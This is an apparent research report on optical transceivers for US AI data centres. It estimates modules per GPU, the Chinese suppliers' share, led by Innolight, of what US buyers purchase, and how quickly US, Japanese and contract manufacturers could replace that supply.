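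The 90% figure cannot be a share of the value of the fastest modules, because chips, many of them imported, make up too much of their material cost. The figure may count types of parts or leave out the imported chips. Lenses, fiber connectors and similar passive parts usually make up 10% to 20% of material cost, but having their suppliers nearby can still save time. A module maker can get a changed part quickly, and a missing lens can stop a production line just as a missing laser can. Public data do not show how much time Chinese makers save this way.

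#### Demand from China's telecom networks

Good data support this explanation for the industry as a whole. Chinese network construction created a home market of $2 billion to $3 billion a year for Chinese transceiver makers, and China accounted for 25% to 35% of all transceivers deployed worldwide from 2018 to 2023, according to LightCounting. Accelink and Hisense grew large on these orders, and parts suppliers also gained customers.

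Innolight fits the pattern of growth through home demand less well. The Chinese telecom equipment maker ZTE was its second-largest customer in 2014, but Google bought more than all of Innolight's other customers combined. Home demand helped create an industry around Innolight but did not provide most of the company's early sales. Home demand also matters much less to Innolight now, as only 5.2% of its revenue comes from mainland China.

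#### State support

The Chinese government has backed network construction and encouraged Chinese buyers to use local suppliers, so some of the home demand is a form of state support. In 2017 the industry ministry gave the Hisense business an award for its home-broadband modules. The Suzhou Industrial Park's investment company was an early shareholder in Innolight, but its stake in 2014 was about a third the size of Google's.

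Direct subsidies appear small in Innolight's recent accounts. Companies often record government grants under "other income", and Innolight reported 60 million yuan in that category for the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of profit. Cheap loans cannot have mattered much either. Innolight had 1.6 billion yuan of borrowings at the end of June, and even an interest rate 5 percentage points lower would save it only about 80 million yuan a year.

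Taxes are a larger item. Innolight's income tax was 14.5% of pre-tax profit. At the standard Chinese company rate of 25%, it would have owed about 1.8 billion yuan more for the six months. Some of that difference may come from lower rates in Thailand or Singapore. China also gives a reduced rate of 15% to many technology companies, including some that compete with Innolight. A tax break on profits gives a company more money to invest only if it is already profitable.

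These accounts cover only recent support to one company. They omit, for example, cheap land for a supplier's factory and help Innolight received before it was profitable. State support may therefore have helped the Chinese industry considerably, but there is little sign that it explains Innolight's lead over other Chinese firms.

#### Engineers near the line and speed of expansion

Keeping engineers close to production should help a company find faults and raise yields sooner. Innolight describes a team of process, electronics, software, mechanical and test engineers who have more than ten years of experience and take each new design into production. There are no good figures comparing this arrangement with those of its rivals. Innolight's Thai plant also suggests that engineers can transfer a process to a distant factory once they have worked it out.

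Cignal AI's revenue figures imply that Innolight's datacom sales grew about 2.7-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while all other suppliers' combined sales grew about 1.8-fold. Innolight grew partly by winning more orders and selling more expensive modules, but it could not have grown so much without adding production quickly. Xinhua reports that Chinese makers have cut delivery times from 12 weeks to eight or fewer, although it names no source and gives no comparison with foreign makers.

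Smaller Chinese firms can also expand quickly. The Wuhan maker increased its yearly capacity for modules of 800G and above from 0.6 million to 1.6 million in the first four months of 2026, according to its filing with HKEX. But it began research on 400G modules only in 2018, a year after Innolight had shown one in public, and did not mass-produce them until 2024. By then the largest buyers had established suppliers, and AI clusters were already moving to 800G.

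#### Joint development with US cloud companies

Early work with US cloud companies best explains why Innolight did better than other Chinese makers. A large customer tells its supplier early what its next network will need, and its orders give the supplier practice building the new module in volume. An existing supplier also has less to prove when the customer qualifies a new module. HKEX filings from Crealights, another Chinese module maker, describe a similar practice of designing products jointly with key customers.

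Google was probably a major Innolight customer before it became a shareholder, because it invested only in September 2014 but accounted for most of Innolight's sales over that whole year. Its stake in the company is therefore probably not why it chose Innolight. Innolight must already have been good at making 40G modules to win those orders. The relationship then gave Innolight money and experience for the next generation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of joint development from that of Innolight's own skill.

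In 2023, having the right customer also seems to have mattered more than being Chinese. Nvidia became a major buyer of optics that year, and LightCounting found that Nvidia's suppliers Innolight, TFC, Fabrinet and Coherent increased their revenue while every other optical supplier it tracked reported a decline. Innolight and TFC are Chinese, but Fabrinet and Coherent are not.

The same process is under way for later generations. Innolight is taking part in a Google project for 2.4T modules. It is also developing 3.2T modules, which Cignal AI expects to enter production in 2028. Wang Runlian reports that Innolight has sent samples of some next-generation products to major customers that are helping to develop them.

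## How many transceivers US AI clusters use and who supplies them

Large US AI clusters need about two to six transceivers per GPU, depending on the network design. Chinese suppliers probably provide 55% to 80% of the fast ones. Both ranges are estimates, because the companies that run these clusters rarely disclose how many modules they buy or from whom.

### Copper inside the rack and fiber between racks

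A GPU in a modern Nvidia cluster exchanges data with other GPUs over two networks. The first connects the GPUs within a rack and carries most of the traffic. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack uses 5,184 copper cables for this network, or 72 per GPU, according to *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The second network connects the racks through layers of switches. Most of its links are too long for copper, so it uses most of the cluster's transceivers.

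SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's 72-GPU rack would not reduce the number of optical modules that clusters need. Some investors had expected a reduction when Nvidia introduced the rack, since it let so many GPUs reach each other over copper. The parts list in Nvidia's *Appendix B*, for clusters of newer GB300 racks, supports SemiAnalysis's finding. Eight of these racks hold 576 GPUs, and each GPU still has its own 800G port, with an optical module, on the network between racks.

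Servers also have slower connections to storage, management computers and outside networks. These connections need transceivers too, though usually fewer than the network between GPUs.

### The count for 100,000 GPUs

Suppose 100,000 GPUs each have one 800G port on the network between racks, and the network is non-blocking, meaning that its three layers of switches have equal capacity. The network needs 100,000 links from the GPUs to the first layer, 100,000 from the first to the second, and 100,000 from the second to the third.

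Those 300,000 links have 600,000 ends, of which 100,000 are at the GPUs and 500,000 are at switches. A module at a GPU serves one port. A 1.6T module in a switch can serve two 800G ports, so the switches need only 250,000 modules. The total is 350,000, or 3.5 per GPU. Other designs give different totals:

| Network for 100,000 GPUs | Optical links | Modules at GPUs | Modules at switches | Modules per GPU |
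|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, one port per switch module | 300,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 6 |
| Three layers, two ports per switch module | 300,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 3.5 |
| Two layers, two ports per switch module | 200,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2.5 |
| Three layers, two ports per switch module, copper from GPU to first switch | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 2 |

The number of layers depends on how many ports a switch has. Nvidia sells a switch with 144 ports of 800G. In a non-blocking network, a first-layer switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the next layer, so it serves 72 GPUs. A second-layer switch can connect to 144 first-layer switches, so two layers can connect at most 10,368 GPUs. Connecting 100,000 GPUs with only two layers would require switches with about 450 ports each.

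Using copper for the first hop eliminates the most modules, but it requires a switch within a meter or so of every GPU. Some Nvidia designs rule this out. They connect each server's eight GPUs to eight different switches, so that GPUs in the same position in different servers are only one switch apart. Each switch serves 72 servers, which fill 18 racks at four servers per rack, so most of the cables are too long for copper.

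A builder can also use fewer modules by reducing network capacity. Halving the capacity between the second and third layers would remove 50,000 links and 50,000 modules, leaving 3 modules per GPU, but the GPUs could no longer all send data across the whole cluster at full speed.

Two-port modules reduce the number of modules needed only while they are twice as fast as the GPUs' ports. Nvidia's Rubin generation has 1.6T network interfaces, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Network Supercycle Extends to 2026*. If each GPU uses a full 1.6T port, a 1.6T module can serve only one GPU, and a three-layer network needs six modules per GPU again. The count would fall back to 3.5 once 3.2T modules became available.

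### Comparison with actual designs

Nvidia (2025) published a reference design for 4,608 GPUs in 576 servers, with two layers of switches. The parts list has 4,608 modules in the servers, 2,034 in the switch ports facing the servers, and 4,608 for the links between the two layers. The 2,034 is probably a typo for 2,304, because each of those modules serves two of the 4,608 server ports. With that correction, the network between GPUs uses 11,520 modules, or 2.5 per GPU, as in the table. Storage and management need another 3,100 to 3,500 modules, or about 0.7 per GPU, depending on the type of storage network.

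A second Nvidia design needs more modules for fewer GPUs, even though its GPU network also has only two layers. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists 8,192 modules for the network between 2,048 GPUs, or 4 per GPU. Each switch module carries 800G, so it serves a single GPU port. The eight GB300 racks also need 4 modules per GPU for the network between GPUs. Their storage, management and outside connections use nearly 1,300 more, or 2.2 per GPU, for a total of just over 6 per GPU.

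Nvidia describes the 4,608-GPU design as a "physical twin" of its main research and development system, so the parts list probably resembles that of a working cluster. No comparable parts list is public for the largest US clusters, such as Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, a transcript from March 2025, Huang calls Colossus the largest single GPU cluster ever and gives 100,000 GPUs as the scale reached so far. With that many GPUs and a non-blocking three-layer network, Colossus would have needed about 350,000 modules if each switch module had two ports, or 600,000 if each had one.

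*Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that some data centers need millions of transceivers. At 3.5 to 6 transceivers per GPU, 2 million would connect about 330,000 to 570,000 GPUs, so "millions" is plausible for the very largest sites but too high for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

### The cost of modules and of idle GPUs

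In the same keynote, Huang held up a transceiver that used 30 watts and cost $1,000 in high volume. He counted six per GPU, which comes to $6,000 and 180 watts. He was introducing switches that need no plug-in transceivers, so he had a reason to choose a high count.

His price is also well above the industry average. According to Cignal AI, almost 20 million modules of 400G and above shipped in the first quarter of 2026, and revenue from all datacom optical components was $7.7 billion. The modules therefore sold for at most about $400 on average. But that average includes many 400G modules, which are cheaper than the 1.6T modules in a new cluster's switches.

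Nvidia does not publish prices for its data center GPUs. If one GPU costs $35,000, 3.5 modules at $400 to $1,000 each would add 4% to 10% to that cost. Huang's six modules would add 17% at $1,000 each.

In late October 2026, Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for one quarter, about three-quarters of it on shorter-lived assets such as processors, according to Wang Runlian. Wang also cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that Microsoft needs 3 million to 4 million 800G modules in 2026. At $400 to $1,000 each, the modules would cost $1.2 billion to $4 billion, or 1% to 3% of a year's spending on shorter-lived assets at that quarter's rate.

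Modules cost little, but they can delay an entire training run because the GPUs must combine their results before starting each new step. If a GPU has only one port on the network between racks and that port has no module, the GPU cannot join a run that spans several racks.

In the 4,608-GPU design, groups of 576 GPUs share first-layer switches. If a shortage left the links above those switches without modules, each group could still do smaller training runs or answer users' requests. But the groups could not train one large model together, which may be the job the company built the cluster to do.

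A $35,000 GPU written off over five years loses about $580 in value each month, even when idle. For 100,000 idle GPUs, the loss would be $58 million a month, and six months of losses would about equal the cost of all 350,000 modules at Huang's price. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay extra for modules that arrive on time.

### What each US buyer needs

The best estimate for a single buyer is for Google. TrendForce's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* (2026) projects shipments of nearly 4 million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in 2026. TrendForce expects these chips to need more than 6 million modules of 800G and above. It also expects two Chinese suppliers, Innolight and Eoptolink, to win nearly 80% of Google's orders, which would be almost 5 million modules.

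The estimate for Google's TPUs is about 1.5 modules per chip, fewer than in any of the Nvidia designs. Google arranges the TPUs in a three-dimensional grid, with each chip linked to six neighbors. Links within a rack are copper. If a rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 block, each of the block's six faces has 16 links leading out, so 96 optical links leave the rack, or 1.5 per chip. These links run to optical switches that redirect the light with tiny mirrors and need no transceivers of their own.

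TrendForce's figure appears to cover only the TPU clusters. Google also buys Nvidia GPUs and runs ordinary data centers, so its total need is probably higher.

For the other buyers, the figures are less reliable:

| Buyer | Estimated need in 2026 | Suppliers named in public reports | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 6 million modules of 800G and above | Innolight and Eoptolink, nearly 80% together | TrendForce |
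| Microsoft | 3 million to 4 million 800G modules | Innolight | Nomura, as cited by Wang |
| Meta | Over 10 million 800G modules | Innolight | A post on an investment platform |
| Amazon | No public estimate found | Eoptolink, Fabrinet | None |
| Nvidia | No public estimate found | Fabrinet, Innolight, Coherent, TFC | None |

Citing the trade site SDxCentral, Wang writes that Innolight sells to Microsoft and Eoptolink sells to Amazon. Neither report gives the supplier's share of the buyer's orders. In *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'*, an article for the Korean outlet inews24, Kwon Seoah (2026) names Nvidia and Meta as customers of Innolight, and Nvidia and Amazon as customers of Fabrinet.

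The figure for Meta comes from Longport's *Equity research*, and its original source is unclear. It would mean that Meta needs at least as many modules as Google and Microsoft combined. Meta is building very large clusters, so this is possible, but the figure is too unreliable to use in a calculation.

Nvidia is unusual in both buying and selling modules. Its reference designs list transceivers under Nvidia part numbers, so an Nvidia-branded module in a US data center might come from a Chinese or a non-Chinese factory. Cignal AI reports that Nvidia already relies heavily on the contract manufacturer Fabrinet. Companies that buy complete Nvidia clusters may therefore depend less on Chinese suppliers than Google does, but Nvidia does not publish how much it buys from each supplier.

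These estimates cover only part of world demand. According to Cignal AI, more than 42 million datacom modules of 400G and above shipped in 2025. At the pace of early 2026, this year's total would be around 80 million. Google and Microsoft together need an estimated 10 million. The rest includes modules for other US buyers, customers elsewhere, and ordinary data center networks.

Supplier sales figures also suggest this dependence. Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers provide over 60% of Innolight's business and that Innolight's datacom revenue was $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the 60% share applied to that revenue, US hyperscalers spent about $1.6 billion with Innolight that quarter, about a fifth of global spending on datacom optical components.

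### How much US deployment depends on Chinese suppliers

No research firm appears to publish the share of modules in US AI clusters that comes from Chinese suppliers, but worldwide figures for modules of 800G and above allow an estimate.

If US buyers use the same mix of suppliers as buyers worldwide, Chinese companies supply at least 73% of their transceivers by revenue, based on Frost & Sullivan's figures for 2025.

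US buyers may instead prefer non-Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers had at most the remaining 27% to sell. Suppose US companies bought 60% of the world's modules at these speeds and took every one that non-Chinese suppliers made. Chinese suppliers would still provide the other 33 points out of 60, or 55% of US purchases. The result depends on the US share of world demand:

| US share of world purchases at 800G and above | Lowest possible Chinese share of US purchases |
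|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 66% |

The US share is probably well above half. Counterpoint Research reports that buyers outside China, mainly US hyperscalers, account for more than 90% of leading Chinese module makers' revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules. Therefore, 60% seems a cautious basis for the low end of the range.

The Chinese share of modules for new US AI clusters is probably between 55% and 80%, and most likely around 70%. Google's orders suggest the upper figure. Other US buyers are unlikely to average much more than that, since Nvidia uses Fabrinet and Coherent as well as Chinese suppliers.

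This estimate measures spending in 2025, so Chinese suppliers' share of modules by count may be somewhat higher. It also includes modules that Chinese suppliers make in Thailand.

Links between data centers are an exception. They use coherent modules, which can send data over much longer distances than ordinary ones. Cignal AI reports that non-Chinese companies dominate this market and make these modules outside China, and that Meta has begun using large numbers of them to join distant sites. Such links let a company train one model across several data centers, but each data center still needs ordinary modules inside.

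### Delays from missing optics, network gear and power

There is good evidence that modules are scarce. Kwon reports that Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), a US module maker, told investors in August 2026 that customers wanted 20% to 40% more than it could supply. Kwon also cites an estimate, without naming its source, that the shortage of some fast modules is as high as 60%. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*, Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro called transceiver supply tight, though he specializes in optics for longer distances.

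A customer ordered more than $200 million of 1.6T modules from AOI and wanted all of them in the fourth quarter of 2026. AOI could commit to only $70 million to $80 million in that quarter because it lacked parts. At $1,000 per module, the remainder would be at least 120,000 modules, enough for the switches in a three-layer network of about 48,000 GPUs. The order is evidence of late modules, but it does not establish that any GPUs stood idle. AOI did not name the customer, which may have had other suppliers or GPUs that were also late.

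The clearest reported case of a US AI site waiting for network equipment is in Childress, Texas, where IREN, a company that rents out computing capacity, was preparing servers for Microsoft. According to Wang, Microsoft asked for a late network upgrade because the existing equipment was not good enough to run newer AI models. In November the building was nearly finished, but IREN was still waiting for equipment and had testing left to do. The target for starting up this capacity moved to January 2027 and could slip to the end of February.

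Wang attributes the delay partly to missing key components but does not identify them as transceivers, so they could be switches, cables or something else. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, which draws on reporting by The Information, also describes pressure on IREN from rising loan costs. Missing optics are therefore only a possible cause of the delay.

Microsoft agreed to pay $9.7 billion over five years for servers at the delayed Texas site, an average of about $160 million a month. In the same period, Microsoft's capital spending was about $5 billion below its forecast because rented capacity was late. The Hong Kong Economic Journal names IREN as one of the companies responsible but reports that its share of the $5 billion is unknown.

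Another of Microsoft's projects was delayed by a late connection to the electricity grid rather than a shortage of transceivers. Microsoft then dropped its plans to rent the site, a UK data center, from the cloud company Nscale.

The strongest warnings about idle GPUs are predictions, and the public record still has no clear case of a large US cluster sitting idle solely because it lacked transceivers. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a US technology lobbying group, told Reuters that many cloud companies had already bought AI chips that could sit unused without transceivers. His group opposes an import ban, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but his reasoning matches how these networks work.

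Documented delays are much longer for long-distance network equipment. The network operator RETN warned in November 2026 that optical network equipment that once arrived within three months now took 12 to 15 months, and sometimes 18, according to the Chinese technology news site IT Home. Prices had risen about 50% since the start of the year. RETN blamed competition from AI data centers and shortages of materials and skilled workers, but acknowledged that some operators had put off upgrades to save money.

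These waiting times are for the equipment that connects a data center to the outside world, and are weak evidence about waits for the modules inside a cluster. The waits can still delay the use of a finished site. RETN advises developers building away from established data center hubs to involve network operators two to five years in advance.

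## Whether US, Japanese and contract manufacturers could replace Chinese supply

Companies outside China could take over part of the Chinese suppliers' US business by the end of 2027, but probably not most of it. Coherent and Lumentum make excellent lasers but have too few assembly lines. Fabrinet has the assembly lines but depends on other companies for designs and orders. Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) plans to grow about tenfold in less than two years, but from a very small base.

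### Coherent and Lumentum

Coherent, the largest module maker outside China, had about 17% of datacom transceiver revenue in 2025 by Counterpoint Research's estimate, second only to Innolight. It makes lasers as well as finished modules. According to Wang, it showed a 3.2T plug-in module in September 2026, so it does not seem to be behind in design.

Coherent's weakness is volume. According to Frost & Sullivan, it earned 8% of the industry's revenue from modules of 800G and above in 2025, while Innolight and Eoptolink together earned 60%. To take over both companies' business, Coherent would have to sell eight and a half times as much. Cignal AI points out that some of Coherent's factories are also in China, so a ban based on where modules are made would cut off supply from those factories too.

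Lumentum is stronger in lasers than in modules. Counterpoint estimates that it had about 6% of finished module revenue in 2025. Its module factories are outside China, but it returned to making modules only recently. Its largest announced factory project is for lasers. Wang reports that Lumentum bought a North Carolina plant from the chip maker Qorvo in March 2026 and plans to convert it to make indium phosphide lasers, with volume production in 2028. The plant will ease the laser shortage, but another factory will still have to assemble the lasers into modules.

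On 2 November 2026, Marvell announced an agreement to combine with Lumentum (Marvell, 2026). The all-share deal values Lumentum's business at about $115 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. Lumentum's shareholders would own about a third of the combined company. Both boards have approved the deal, but shareholders and regulators have not. China's regulator may need to approve it, because both companies sell parts to Chinese module makers. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028.

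The agreement between Marvell and Lumentum does not itself add a factory, and the companies will stay separate until it closes, so it should hardly change the supply of modules before 2028. After that, Marvell could design its DSPs and Lumentum's lasers together, which the companies expect to shorten development. Marvell would also sell both of these scarce parts to Innolight and Eoptolink while competing with them in modules, and in a shortage it could keep more of the parts for its own modules.

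### Applied Optoelectronics as a test case

AOI, based in Sugar Land near Houston, has the most detailed public plans of any US supplier. It makes modules, lasers and cable television equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, its datacom revenue was $81 million, compared with Innolight's $2.6 billion.

AOI's data center revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $155.6 million in the third quarter, up from $43.9 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). But Innolight's revenue for the same quarter was $4.17 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). Although AOI nearly doubled its sales in six months, Innolight's lead in quarterly revenue grew from about $2.5 billion to $4 billion. Innolight's quarterly revenue rose by about $2.6 billion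 over the past year, 17 times AOI's quarterly data center revenue.

AOI's forecasts are much larger than its current sales:

| When AOI gave the figures | Monthly capacity at the time | Monthly capacity planned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Not given | About 100,000 800G modules by the end of 2025, about 35% in the US |
| August 2026 | Nearly 200,000, up from nearly 100,000 at the end of March | About 650,000 by the end of 2026; over 930,000 by the end of 2027, more than half in Texas |
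| November 2026 | Nearly 330,000 | Over 1 million by the end of 2027, just under 30% in Texas |

The 2025 plan comes from the trade site Converge Digest. The near-term August figures come from a statement by Applied Optoelectronics, and those for 2027 come from Bu Shuqing's article *美国光模块龙头AAOI电话会* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Wang reports the November figures. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are mainly for 800G and 1.6T modules.

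AOI has increased its capacity, but later than planned. At the end of March 2026 it was still just short of the 100,000 a month it had planned for the end of 2025. To reach 650,000 by the end of 2026, it would have to nearly double its capacity in the last eight weeks of the year.

The planned share for Texas has also shrunk. In August AOI expected to build more than 465,000 modules a month there by the end of 2027. Wang's figures imply about 300,000, even though the planned total has risen. Late power equipment in Texas may explain part of the change. The lower figure is more recent, but I would treat it with some caution because Wang writes for a Chinese news site and argues that the US cannot do without Chinese modules.

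AOI expects to build the rest of its modules in Ningbo (China), Taiwan and elsewhere. A ban based on factory location would therefore also remove some of AOI's capacity.

### Why AOI ships less than its stated capacity

Applied Optoelectronics (2026) told investors that it sold $12.8 million of 800G modules in the second quarter, or about 32,000 modules at $400 each. Its stated capacity for 800G and 1.6T modules at the start of that quarter was nearly 100,000 a month, or about 300,000 a quarter, so it sold only about a tenth of what it said it could make. If the price per module was higher, the fraction would be smaller.

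Timing explains part of the gap. AOI's capacity figures describe what its production lines could build on the day of the announcement, while its revenue comes from modules built, tested and delivered over the previous weeks or months. When capacity doubles within a few months, sales will lag well behind it.

Parts shortages are another cause, because even a fully equipped production line stops if it runs out of either DSPs or the amplifiers that boost the signal from the photodetector. AOI was short of both, Zhao Ying writes in *AAOI二季度营收同比增86.4%，数据中心收入破亿，需求超出产能20%，下半年资本开支将持续加码*, also for Wallstreetcn.

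Customer approval can also delay sales. In August, a large data center customer had not yet approved AOI's 1.6T module, and AOI expected approval within two to three weeks. The same lines can make 800G and 1.6T modules, and production differs mostly in the final tests. AOI could therefore count the lines as 1.6T capacity before this customer would buy its 1.6T modules in volume.

Shortages of other equipment and components can also hold back transceiver sales. AOI expected to lose $20 million to $25 million of 100G module sales in the third quarter because a customer could not get enough switches from a supplier that was short of memory chips.

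AOI expected to close some of the gap in the third quarter, with 800G sales growing nearly fivefold to about $60 million. At $400 each, that would be 150,000 modules, about a quarter of what AOI's lines could make at August's rate. In August, the company expected total revenue of about $1.1 billion in 2026. That total should now be about $1.0 billion, since AOI took in about $613 million in the first three quarters and forecasts $385 million to $420 million for the fourth.

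AOI's plan for 2027 is much more demanding. Its managers think data center transceivers could bring in $471 million a month by the middle of that year, compared with about $52 million a month in the third quarter of 2026. Modules slower than 800G brought in only about $32 million a month in the second quarter. If that doesn't change, AOI would need about $440 million a month from 800G and 1.6T modules. With a capacity of 650,000 to 930,000 modules a month, it would have to run every line full and charge an average of about $470 to $675 per module. That price is plausible if many of the modules are 1.6T, but AOI has so far sold only a fraction of what its lines could make.

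The expansion is also expensive for a company of AOI's size. AOI spent $565.5 million on capital investment in the second quarter, about ten times its gross profit. Innolight can pay for much of its growth from profits, but AOI has to use savings or raise money from investors, lenders or customers.

Long-term contracts make it easier to raise that money. According to Wang, an existing cloud customer promised AOI in October at least 10% of its orders for 1.6T modules from June 2026 to May 2029, if AOI can deliver. Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026), published on 24 November, may concern the same contract or another one.

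A promise to buy 10% of a customer's modules from AOI is small compared with AOI's production plans. A customer that needed 3 million 1.6T modules a year would have to order 300,000 from AOI, or 25,000 a month. That would use 2.5% of the capacity of a factory network able to make 1 million a month. The contract also leaves the customer free to buy the other 90% elsewhere, including from Chinese suppliers.

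### Fabrinet and other contract manufacturers

Fabrinet may be better placed than AOI to add large volumes. It already builds modules in Thailand for Nvidia and others, with trained workers and parts suppliers nearby, and its customers supply the designs.

Fabrinet is also short of parts. Earlier in 2026 it told investors that widespread shortages were keeping its shipments below demand. Production lines in its tenth building, in Chonburi province, already bring in revenue, and Wang reports that Fabrinet plans to start building an eleventh in January 2027. The eleventh building will probably add little output before 2028, because once it is built Fabrinet will still have to fit out clean rooms, install machines and win customers' approval.

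Cignal AI says two US contract manufacturers, Sanmina and Jabil, could also gain from a ban. It thinks they would have to invest heavily first, and would want confidence that Washington would not reverse the policy six months later. A module factory takes years to earn back its cost. If the government lifted a ban soon after the factory opened, Innolight and Eoptolink could return with larger plants and lower costs, and the factory's owner might never recover its investment. Even a strict ban may therefore attract little investment if manufacturers doubt that it will last.

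### Broadcom and the Japanese and Taiwanese makers

Broadcom has little reason to make more modules, because it can sell its higher-margin chips whichever company does the assembly.

Japan's strength is also in parts, such as Mitsubishi Electric's EMLs. An NTT subsidiary and the cable maker Furukawa Electric are developing ways to mass-produce small optical chips, with support from NEDO, the Japanese government's research funding agency. The work may help Japan with later generations of transceivers, but it will not supply 800G modules for 2027.

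The Taiwanese network equipment maker Gemtek announced a joint venture with the US company Starman in October 2026. They plan to invest $45 million to make 800G and 1.6T modules in the US, and expect to take at least six months to reach volume production. Innolight's expansion plan implies a cost of at least $42 or so for each module of yearly capacity. At $42, $45 million would pay for the capacity to make about 1 million modules a year, and probably fewer in the US.

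Nokia and Corning are also adding US capacity for optical products. Lü Mingyang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Li Na that new US production could not fully replace existing supply in the short term, even counting output from Nokia, Corning, Coherent, Lumentum and AOI.

### What sets the pace of expansion

Floor space is the easy part of expanding transceiver production. AOI had less than 65,000 square feet of manufacturing space in greater Houston in mid-2025. A year later it had secured more than 1.6 million, about 25 times as much. Over the same period its 800G sales rose to only $12.8 million a quarter, because a company must do much more than secure a building before it can ship modules.

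In August, AOI expected to start production in a leased building beside its headquarters around the end of September. By November, it planned to move existing module lines there in December, freeing space at headquarters to make lasers. New lines will come several months later than planned because transformers, cables and other power equipment have not arrived. AOI's finance chief attributes the delay to data centers buying the same equipment.

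Counterpoint says Western suppliers fall short mainly in clean-room capacity, yield and automated packaging, which places and aligns the lasers, lenses and fibers. About $280 million of AOI's second-quarter investment was advance payments for equipment that had yet to arrive.

The factory also needs workers to run the lines and find faults. In February AOI announced an expansion in Texas costing up to $300 million, with 500 new jobs, mostly in programming and operating automated lines. According to the magazine *Optics & Photonics News*, cited by Wang, the US industry's greatest shortage is of technicians who can work in production, testing and troubleshooting. A study Wang cites estimates that US photonics companies will need about 42,000 more technicians by 2030, and that training them would require about 100 more programs in the US.

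Even then, the customer has to approve the new line. Lumentum said in its annual report that some customers buy only small samples until they have approved a production line. A company may need approval again if it moves an existing product to a new plant or another contract manufacturer. Coherent therefore could not ship its machines from China to Malaysia and resume deliveries the next month.

Some manufacturers depend on having suppliers nearby. In Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, an unnamed network equipment vendor described supply chains built around production in Malaysia or China. A plant in Texas could import its lenses and housings, but it would need to hold more stock and wait longer for revised parts.

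Price is another obstacle to production in the US. The vendor expected US-made equipment to cost about 25% more, while customers expected to pay a premium of 5% to 7%. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 350,000 modules at $1,000 each, a 25% premium would come to about $88 million, roughly the value lost if all the GPUs stood idle for six weeks. Buyers would gladly pay that to get through a shortage, but they don't have that reason while they can still get Chinese modules on time.

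Shortages of DSPs and lasers slow all manufacturers, but they may matter less if US buyers had to replace Chinese modules than they do now. If Innolight stopped building modules for US buyers, other manufacturers could buy some of the chips it would have used. This supports Cignal AI's view that assembly, testing and approved capacity would be harder to replace than lasers. Not all of the chips would become available, because Innolight could keep building for customers elsewhere and has the money to pay suppliers in advance.

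### How long replacement would take

The published estimates are closer to each other than they first appear, because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Western suppliers cannot absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months | Existing suppliers such as Coherent and Lumentum expand, without a specified location |
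| Cignal AI | It would take years for Fabrinet to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine | Production moves outside China, and assembly stays scarcer than lasers |
| Two vendors in Fierce Network | Two to three years for a rushed effort, and perhaps five to ten for the whole supply chain | Production moves to the US |
| AOI | Over 1 million modules a month by the end of 2027 | Power, machines, parts and customer approvals arrive on schedule |

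Counterpoint thinks Chinese supply cannot be replaced in the next 12 to 24 months. Counted from August 2026, that period ends between August 2027 and August 2028. Counterpoint gives no date for when Western suppliers would catch up.

The vendors' longer estimates are for building a US supply chain, which is harder than moving production to Thailand or Malaysia. Those countries already have trained workers and parts suppliers, while the US would need new ones. One of the vendors told Fierce Network that nobody was making transceivers in the US "at any volume". That is fair, because although AOI makes some in Texas, its late-2025 plan for the US came to about 35,000 modules a month, little more than 1% of what US buyers now need. The vendors also buy modules, so they have an interest in making a ban look costly.

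AOI's plan could succeed without contradicting the others. It covers only one company, which has an interest in encouraging its investors. Even if AOI reaches 1 million modules a month, most of the Chinese volume would still need to be replaced.

Replacing Chinese suppliers with factories elsewhere in Asia would probably take until 2029 or later. Lumentum's North Carolina plant will not produce in volume until 2028, and Fabrinet's next building will probably add little before then. Once both are running, suppliers would still have to catch up with several years of growth in demand. A government could shorten the wait by guaranteeing purchases or paying part of the cost. One vendor cited a federal broadband program that required US-made equipment and gave manufacturers assurance that customers would pay more for it.

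### Announced additions and demand by the end of 2027

The three largest Chinese exporters received $3.9 billion, or 51%, of the $7.7 billion spent on datacom optics in the first quarter of 2026. If US buyers accounted for 60% of that revenue, as Cignal AI estimates they do for Innolight, they spent about $2.4 billion with the three companies. At $400 to $500 per module, that is 4.7 million to 5.9 million modules in the quarter, or roughly 20 million a year.

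If Chinese suppliers provide about 70% of US purchases, the US total is about 29 million transceivers a year, of which 9 million come from other suppliers. The table compares these volumes with the only non-Chinese expansions that have usable figures. It assumes that AOI and the Starman joint venture meet their plans in full, run every line at capacity and sell only to US buyers.

| | Modules per year |
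|---|---|
| US purchases at the pace of early 2026 | 29 million |
| From non-Chinese suppliers | 9 million |
| Added by AOI by the end of 2027 | 11 million |
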